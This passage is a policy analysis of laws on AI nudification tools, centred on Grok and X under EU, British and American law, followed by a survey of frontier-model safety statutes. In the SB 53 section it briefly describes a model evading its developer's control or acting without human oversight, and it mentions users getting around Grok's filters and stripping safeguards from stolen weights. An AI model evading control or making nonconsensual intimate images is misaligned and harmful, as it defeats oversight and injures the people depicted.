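The Digital Services Act covers many harms on online platforms, from scam advertisements to illegal pictures. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) applies Articles 34 and 35 of the Act to this case. These articles require X to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of its service. The largest platforms report on these risks every year, and they must also send the Commission a separate assessment before adding a feature that could critically affect them.

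Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok. X could legitimately omit Grok only if it fell outside the service X had to assess. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X was also optimistic about the risks it did cover. In one report, it called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

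Like employers under New York City's hiring law, X decided for itself what its duties covered. But X's reports were public, so an outside researcher could find what was missing from them.

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including the risk of gender-based violence. They are also examining whether X sent the Commission the separate assessment before it introduced Grok's features. The second question should be easier to answer, because the Commission knows what X sent. X could still argue that the features were not important enough to require an assessment.

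The Grok case was still pending on 3 December, when the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements in a case it had opened in April 2024. If the Grok case moves at the same pace, preliminary findings will come around September 2028. That forecast is uncertain because it rests on one case and because, as Vergnolle notes, the American government is pressing the EU to enforce the law less. A final decision would take longer, because the company can first examine the evidence and reply. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide revenue, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

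The Digital Services Act was a reasonable fit for Grok on X, but it doesn't fit every nudification tool. Its systemic-risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they don't cover a small website that digitally undresses people in photographs.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act is also a broad law on platforms. Companies must assess the risk of illegal content on their services, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering priority illegal content, and remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. Priority content includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, whether a person or a machine made the picture.

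Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's public case record, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage determines the maximum for any company with more than £180 million in qualifying revenue.

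In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them. X changed its conduct without a penalty, but Ofcom said the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

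In October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the illegal pictures themselves and had not issued a provisional notice. It must issue one if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, and it must let X respond before making a final decision.

### A chatbot outside the platform

The Online Safety Act covers many harms but only certain kinds of service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the law completely if it meets three conditions:

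- people can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- it doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer them;
- it can't generate pornography.

A company whose chatbot fails one of these tests may still have few duties. If the chatbot can generate pornography, for example, the company must check users' ages, but that duty protects children from seeing pornography and does little for the person shown in a fake nude.

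X's duties on illegal content apply when someone uses Grok on X to make a fake nude of a colleague and other users can see the picture. xAI has no equivalent duty if the person instead makes the picture in the stand-alone Grok app and keeps it on a phone. Ofcom concluded that it couldn't investigate the stand-alone service for creating illegal images, though it continued to consider a case about age checks.

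Ofcom also has limited power to stop a service quickly. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, identifies several obstacles:

- Ofcom must show that the breach is continuing, so it can't get an order against a service that has stopped but could easily start again.
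- An unpaid fine isn't enough for an order if the service has otherwise come into compliance.
- An interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one.

Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom impose temporary measures itself in urgent cases. Such a power would have been relevant in early January, when the pictures were spreading and Ofcom had only begun to collect evidence. Because it would let Ofcom restrict a service before proving a breach, Griffiths says it would need limits and safeguards.

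Ofcom has made its expectations of platforms more specific, warning companies in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

### Data-protection and criminal inquiries

As in the Clearview cases, a general privacy law covered some of the conduct that a more specialised law had missed. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened a data-protection investigation into X and xAI. According to Ofcom's February update, the investigation covers the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built safeguards against harmful pictures. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever someone uploads it, so the investigation doesn't depend on whether Grok's users can see one another's pictures.

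French prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation by mid-January, after complaints about deepfakes. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. A criminal case could punish individuals as well as companies, but prosecutors must usually prove what those individuals knew or intended, which is more than a regulator investigating X's risk assessments has to prove.

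### What the AI Act missed

The EU AI Act was in force throughout the incident but offered victims little. None of its first eight bans mentioned nudification, and its duty to label deepfakes hadn't yet taken effect. Even if that duty had applied in January, labels would have identified the pictures as fake but wouldn't have removed them or prevented anyone from making more.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the 2026 amending regulation did not include a ban on nudification, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, two months after the scandal. They agreed on the text in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

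### The wording of the EU ban

Article 5 of the amended AI Act forbids supplying or using AI systems that produce or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It makes exceptions for lawful purposes, such as police investigations and testing whether a system complies.

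A provider breaks the law if its system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the law if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

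The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation explains how the ban applies to less obvious cases:

| Example | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A website that offers to undress anyone in a photograph | Yes, because that is its purpose |
| A general chatbot that readily makes fake nudes and has no effective filter | Yes, even though it has many other uses |
| A chatbot with up-to-date filters, which a user defeats in a way the provider couldn't reasonably foresee | Probably not, if the provider responds to the misuse |
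| A realistic picture of a real person in a bikini | No, unless it shows intimate parts or sexual activity |
| A cartoonish nude | No |
| An app that shows customers how clothes would look on them | No, if it doesn't expose intimate parts |
| A change to the background of an existing nude photograph | No, because the change doesn't increase exposure |

X's January restrictions covered pictures of real people in bikinis and underwear, but the EU's ban leaves out many of these pictures. A person shown in one without their consent may find it degrading, but would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

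The ban defines the prohibited images more precisely than the safeguards. The preamble lists possible measures, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and monitoring for abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because this is a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule, the ban's application to general chatbots will become clearer only as authorities decide cases. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

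A stricter rule would have been difficult to apply. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch warns that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, and questions whether a company should be liable for every conceivable use of its system. Open-source models are particularly hard to control because people can download and alter them. Köver explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that someone who removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version.

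Grok as it worked in early January would probably have broken the new ban wherever it produced realistic nudity or explicit activity. Users got the images through ordinary requests, without modifying the software, so xAI would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate. The AI Office would supervise both Grok on X and the stand-alone service, because X is a very large platform and xAI built Grok on its own model. The EU's ban therefore avoids the gap between the two versions that limited Ofcom.

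But the preamble makes X's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining AI embedded in the platform, and X had left Grok out of its reports. The AI Office can still open its own investigation, and may need to whenever a platform's report omits the system that causes the harm.

### Britain's new offences

In Britain, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent was already a crime, including when the image was made with AI. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image without consent or ask someone else to create it, even if the image is never shared.

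Parliament had already passed the new offences in the Data (Use and Access) Act, but the government hadn't brought them into force. The delay over the winter came from the government's timetable rather than the difficulty of drafting a law. Ofcom's case against X doesn't address the creation of the pictures because creating them wasn't yet an offence, and so wasn't one of the priority offences that platforms had to guard against.

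These offences mainly reach users, whereas the EU's ban mainly reaches suppliers. The AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for private purposes and leaves their conduct to national criminal law. In January, British ministers also confirmed plans to criminalise the supply of nudification tools, which would bring Britain closer to the EU's approach.

### New bans or better enforcement

Vergnolle doubts that more legislation is the best response. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and few kinds of content are more clearly illegal than child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle asks how the Commission will deal with disinformation or addictive design if it can't enforce the Act here. A new ban doesn't speed up investigations, and the AI Office has few staff to enforce it.

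The Commission responds that older duties are triggered too late. In its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says that removing pictures after the harm is done "is not nearly enough". For many victims the harm begins when other people see a picture, and a platform can't recall the copies those people have saved. A ban on the tool can prevent the picture from being made.

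A breach of the ban may also be easier to prove in some cases than a breach of the Digital Services Act, which requires the Commission to show that X managed the risks of a very large service badly. Under the ban, an inspector could give a chatbot a set of ordinary requests and record how often it makes prohibited pictures. If it did so in 60 of 100 attempts, that would be strong evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. If it did so in only two, the authority and the company would probably argue about whether the safeguards were adequate. The case against a site that advertises nudification is simpler still, because the advertising shows the site's purpose.

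Regulators often find it easier to identify such sites than to punish them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU as the ban took effect. One day is too little time to judge the law, but the final text had been available to companies since July. National authorities supervise most of these sites. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver, while some other countries had not appointed a supervisor by the summer. Even a well-staffed authority may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous company with no assets in Europe, as regulators found with Clearview.

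On the day the ban began, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. These companies have offices and large revenues in the EU, so a regulator can put more pressure on them than on the sites. The narrow ban makes clear that the tools are illegal, and the broad law lets the Commission act against businesses that help people find them.

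Grok on X is therefore a weak argument for new legislation, because the main European platform law already applied to it and the investigation hasn't finished. The case for new bans rests on tools and images outside the big platforms, where British law had a specific gap and the EU's systemic-risk duties didn't apply.

### How long each response took

X restricted Grok nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, before any regulator had reached a finding. By then, India had sent X a formal notice, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, according to Simmons & Simmons. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each response contributed to X's decision. The restriction on new pictures applied only where they were illegal, which suggests that X was considering national laws as well as bad publicity. X's announcement of the restrictions doesn't show how well they worked.

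| Response | Starting point | Result by early December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's restrictions on Grok | Ofcom contacted X on 5 January | Announced on 14 January | 9 days |
| British offence of creating or requesting intimate images | Ofcom contacted X on 5 January | In force on 6 February | 1 month |
| EU nudification ban | Parliament adopted its version on 26 March | Applied from 2 December | 8 months |
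| Online Safety Act case | Opened on 12 January | No decision; narrowed after 9 months | Nearly 11 months so far |
| Digital Services Act case | Opened on 26 January | No decision | 10 months so far |
| British data-protection inquiry | Opened on 3 February | No known decision | 10 months so far |
| French criminal investigation | Opened by 15 January | No known decision | Nearly 11 months so far |

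## American deepfake laws in use and in court

Congress and the states have mostly dealt with deepfakes through narrow statutes. The federal Take It Down Act covers the publication of intimate images, more than twenty states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and Minnesota has banned nudification tools. The federal act is in force, and regulators have begun sending warnings under it. But a judge struck down California's election deepfake laws, and an appeals court suspended Minnesota's ban two months after it took effect.

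### The crime in the Take It Down Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and posts it on a forum. A prosecutor has to prove that:

- he knowingly published it using an online service;
- the colleague is identifiable, and a reasonable person couldn't tell the picture from a real one;
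- she didn't consent to its publication;
- she hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture isn't a matter of public concern;
- he meant to harm her, or the publication did harm her psychologically, financially or in reputation.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person shown is under 18, the maximum is three years, and the prosecutor must prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a fake can also be a crime.

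The picture, the account records and the victim's testimony could establish most of these elements. Nobody has to explain how the software works or choose a definition of fairness, as they would in a case about biased hiring. But the crime consists of publishing the image, so someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it on their phone doesn't commit it, although they would break Britain's new law.

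The offence also excludes images that count as child pornography under older federal law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) mentions a federal prosecution of a Minnesota school employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the photographs into abuse images. Counting only Take It Down Act cases would therefore miss some of the most serious prosecutions over AI-made images.

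Victims can't sue under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*, lists "civil remedies", but the statute contains no private right of action. The closest remedy is restitution, which a court must order when it convicts someone, so a victim gets none if the attacker is anonymous or prosecutors decline to bring charges.

### Removal within 48 hours

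The Act's other main part applies to platforms. A person shown in an intimate image can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that its publication wasn't consensual, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Its chairman had just sent letters about the Act to large companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Reddit (FTC, 2026). On 20 May the agency wrote to twelve websites that offer nudification tools and accused them of giving people no way to request removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC didn't name the sites publicly.

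ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per offence. A platform that ignored 100 valid removal requests could owe about $5.3 million if each counted as one offence. The article also says the FTC told the sites in its letters to stop offering nudification tools, but the Act doesn't ban those tools. A site with a proper removal process could comply with this part of the Act and keep making fake nudes.

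The removal duty may not apply to some sites. It covers services that mainly host content from users, and those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. A website that sends each fake nude only to the customer who ordered it could argue that it does neither. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap for chatbots whose users can't see one another's pictures.

The FTC has since also worked on public education. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to an online complaint form, and it scheduled an information event for librarians in December. Warnings and advice aren't findings or penalties, but publicity could matter more here than it did for New York City's hiring law, because people who ask a platform to remove a picture know when the 48 hours end and can check whether it is still there.

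### False requests

Critics expect people to use the removal duty against lawful pictures. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers accepts that intimate images shared without consent do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

The Act's incentives support part of this criticism. Suppose a platform thinks a removal request has only a 2 percent chance of being valid. If the FTC would impose the maximum penalty for wrongly refusing, the expected cost of refusing is about $1,060. Removing the picture costs the platform almost nothing, and the Act protects it from liability for removing a picture in good faith based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and doesn't require the platform to hear from whoever posted the picture.

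The removal duty also has fewer limits than the crime. A prosecutor must prove that a picture isn't a matter of public concern, but the removal provisions have no exception for pictures that are. A politician could try to use them to take down a newsworthy photograph that would be legal to publish.

Supporters can reply that a request must come from the person shown or an authorised representative, with a signature and contact details, which makes anonymous mass complaints harder. Platforms violate the Act only if they fail to "reasonably comply", so an honest mistake may not lead to a penalty. A longer review would also leave real victims' pictures online while copies spread. These are good reasons for a short deadline, but they don't justify the lack of a penalty for knowingly sending false requests, which Congress could add without slowing removal.

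### Why courts examine narrow speech laws closely

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including pictures and video. Judges are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, since a government that could choose which subjects people may depict could also suppress its critics. Such a law usually has to pass strict scrutiny, a test that requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

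Courts apply an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to laws that affect speech without singling out its content, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest and can't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

This distinction puts many harm-specific laws at a disadvantage. A statute against fake nudes or fake campaign videos has to describe the content it forbids, whereas a general negligence law doesn't mention any particular content. But a carefully limited law is more likely to pass strict scrutiny, because it restricts less lawful speech.

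In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on distributing private sexual images without consent (Masnick, 2026, *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*). The court refused to treat these images as a new category of unprotected speech, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny. It met that standard because it defined the images precisely, applied only to intentional distribution without consent, and had seven exemptions, including some for journalists, doctors and researchers.

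### Election deepfakes

Laws on election deepfakes are harder to defend because they regulate political speech, and satirists also make fake videos of politicians. At least 22 states had restricted election deepfakes by April 2025, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited in The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024. One let people sue over deceptive AI-made election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody Kamala Harris campaign ad that imitated her voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A federal judge blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section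 230, a federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for users' posts.

Minnesota's 2023 ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections has lasted longer, mainly because its opponents were slow. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who shares satirical videos of politicians, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case continues. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed that she could challenge the law but refused the injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the refusal to her waiting 16 months after the law passed. The court added that the trial judge could probably have reached a final decision during the year-long appeal if the two sides had not agreed to pause the case, according to an extract from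 the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. X Corp. brought its own challenge in April 2025, arguing that the law violates the right to free speech, is too vague, and conflicts with Section 230, which is the argument that defeated California's platform law.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In 2026 Minnesota also tried to prevent people from making fake nudes. Three women told a legislative committee that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them from ordinary photographs. One said he had done the same to more than 80 women. Another said she stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were.

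The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids the owner of a website, app or other service from "nudifying" images or letting users do so. To nudify an image means to make a realistic picture from it that shows an identifiable person's intimate part when the original didn't. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for punitive damages, legal fees and up to three times their actual losses. Tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill are exempt, which probably protects ordinary photo-editing software.

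Minnesota's ban on AI nudification passed by 197 votes to one, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). But it has few of the limits that kept the state's earlier law on private images from being struck down.

| | Minnesota's private-images law | Take It Down Act (crime) | Minnesota's nudification law |
|---|---|---|---|
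| Forbidden conduct | Distributing a private image | Publishing a real or fake image | Providing a tool, or making an image for a user |
| If the person shown consents | Lawful | Lawful | Still forbidden |
| Knowledge or intent | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Exception for matters of public concern | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforcement channel | Prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | Attorney general and victims |

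A cancer patient might upload a photograph of herself to a surgeon's app to see how her chest could look after reconstruction. If the result is realistic and the app takes no special skill to use, the app's owner appears to break the Minnesota law, even though the patient asked for the picture. The EU's nudification ban would allow this use because she consented.

The Minnesota law also lacks the EU ban's defence for companies with adequate safeguards. A chatbot's owner might therefore owe a penalty when one user gets past a good filter, unless doing so took enough skill to qualify for the exemption.

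### xAI's case against Minnesota

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its complaint calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 forbidden images could owe $50 billion, as Columbia Gorge News reports. That is the maximum, and companies sued under Illinois's biometric law paid far less than their theoretical totals. TechSpot reports that xAI also gave examples of harmless pictures the law might cover, such as men without shirts and people in swimwear. Minnesota's criminal code makes the objection plausible, because its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and doesn't limit "breast" to women.

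| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The governor signs the law |
| 27 July | xAI sues |
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses an emergency order |
| 1 August | The law takes effect |
| 4 September | Frank refuses a preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals |
| 9 September | News that Frank has also refused to suspend the law during the appeal |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit suspends the law during the appeal |

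Frank ruled that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm, reasoning that the company wouldn't have waited nearly three months to sue if it had truly feared such harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and didn't decide them, MPR News (2026) reports.

The Eighth Circuit's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may doubt that the law is constitutional, or may only want to prevent penalties while they consider the case. No later ruling was known by early December. The attorney general is the only defendant, so the order may not stop victims from suing under the law themselves.

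Minnesota mainly argues that its law regulates conduct, not speech. In the state's view, Grok's image generator is a tool, and banning one of its functions is like banning devices that break digital locks. The state also argues that xAI can't defend its users' right to make these pictures, since xAI says it forbids them too. Finally, because xAI has challenged the whole law, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, such as banning images of child abuse, which have no constitutional protection.

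The comparison with digital locks is imperfect because an inspector can identify a lock-breaking device by what it does to the lock, but must look at what the resulting picture shows to identify nudification. A court could therefore decide that the law is content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The missing consent exception would then be hard to defend, because a less restrictive law could include one and still protect victims. Masnick, who condemns nudification apps, considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" for this reason and thinks a ban limited to AI-made images of child abuse might have survived.

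The state's argument about the whole law is more likely to succeed. Most people who use these tools on someone else's photograph probably don't have that person's consent, so lawful uses like the surgeon's app may be a small share of the total. The court could leave the law in place and let the owners of such apps bring their own cases.

The law affected xAI before any final ruling. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company had changed Grok for users in Minnesota by the time Frank ruled in September. This is stronger evidence of a law's effect than X's worldwide restrictions in January, because the change applied to the one state with the new law.

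### Other cases over Grok

State officials have also used older laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026. Police in several places have arrested Grok users, and South Carolina's attorney general announced four arrests on charges involving child abuse material. Some arrests followed reports from X itself, according to Masnick's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

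xAI says that in 2026 it suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports, though some investigations may still be under way. The company has also begun suing users who, it alleges, got around Grok's safeguards. Arrests and lawsuits against users can't help everyone, because more than half of victims don't know who made the pictures, according to testimony that Minnesota cited in its brief.

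Victims seeking compensation have sued xAI. Five children have brought a class action in California, alleging that Grok users turned their photographs into sexual images. Two Arkansas families filed suits in July 2026 over pictures of daughters under 15, and a British member of Parliament has sued over fake images of herself. The Take It Down Act gives these people no claim against xAI, so they must rely on other laws.

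Minnesota's brief reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these suits and other claims. The sum isn't an admission of liability, and the brief doesn't give the share that concerns Grok's pictures. But the amount suggests that private lawsuits worry the company at least as much as the FTC's penalties of $53,088 per offence.

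### What narrow laws gained and lost

Narrow drafting made it easier for legislators to agree. The House passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote, according to LegisLetter's *S. 146*. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, spent two years arguing over their broad law and then replaced it. The subject probably mattered as much as the narrow scope, since few politicians want to vote against protecting people from fake nude images.

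The narrow laws didn't always take effect quickly. Miers traces the federal act to October 2023, when classmates made fake nudes of two high-school students. The act's criminal provision took effect 19 months later and its removal duty 31 months later. Minnesota moved faster, and its ban took effect less than six months after the first committee hearing in February 2026.

Each law also has gaps. The federal act punishes publication and requires removal, but it permits the tools and gives victims no right to sue. Minnesota's law covers the tools and lets victims sue, but it applies in only one state and lacks a consent exception, which would have made it easier to defend. Broad laws can face free-speech challenges as well, as xAI's suit against Colorado shows, so this risk doesn't come from narrowness alone. Minnesota's legislators could reduce the risk by adding exceptions for consent and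 for companies with effective safeguards. The law would still address a single harm, but it would cover fewer harmless uses that the attorney general would have to defend in court.

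## Frontier-model laws: separate statutes and a chapter in a general one

California, New York and Illinois each have a separate statute on frontier models, while the EU regulates them in one chapter of the AI Act. All four laws require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, and to report serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026. The EU's duties for developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. By early December 2026, neither law had led to a known penalty.

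### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

Suppose a company found that its model gave some help with making such a weapon, and released it with a filter that users could easily bypass. If someone then used the model to hurt people and the attorney general sued, a court could have decided that a careful developer would have done more, even if the company had followed its own safety plan exactly. The drawback was that no court had yet ruled on what a careful frontier developer does.

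Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a "weaker sequel" that attempts to write those recommendations into law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

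### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does if it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. About every three months, it sends a confidential summary of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

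These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
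- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations, but only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer who guards a model against theft probably qualifies, but a salesperson who hears about a theft would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

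Employees who do qualify can sue over retaliation. If an engineer shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that made New York's RAISE Act much more like California's SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of an incident.

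| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
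| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developers pay for administration | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters because critics of broad laws worry that enforcers' budgets won't grow with their work. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must register with the new office and share its running costs. The office can also make rules and consider new reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information without waiting for legislators.

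The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls, and describes any material departures from the law's requirements or the developer's framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

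The state is guaranteed only a redacted copy of the audit report, and the audit doesn't cover the separate duty to report incidents.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set" and expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If so, separate state laws may cause less conflict than critics of splitting fear, but states that copy one another's definitions also copy the gaps in them.

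### The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties but not to those in the state laws.

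The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what the provider has promised, but they are vague. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving what it means.

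A voluntary code of practice makes the duties more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, much as SB 53 requires, and to follow set procedures for testing and reporting. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust". A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

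Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, 3 percent of worldwide revenue for a large company. A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

### If someone steals a model's weights

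A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Someone who steals them can also remove the model's safeguards.

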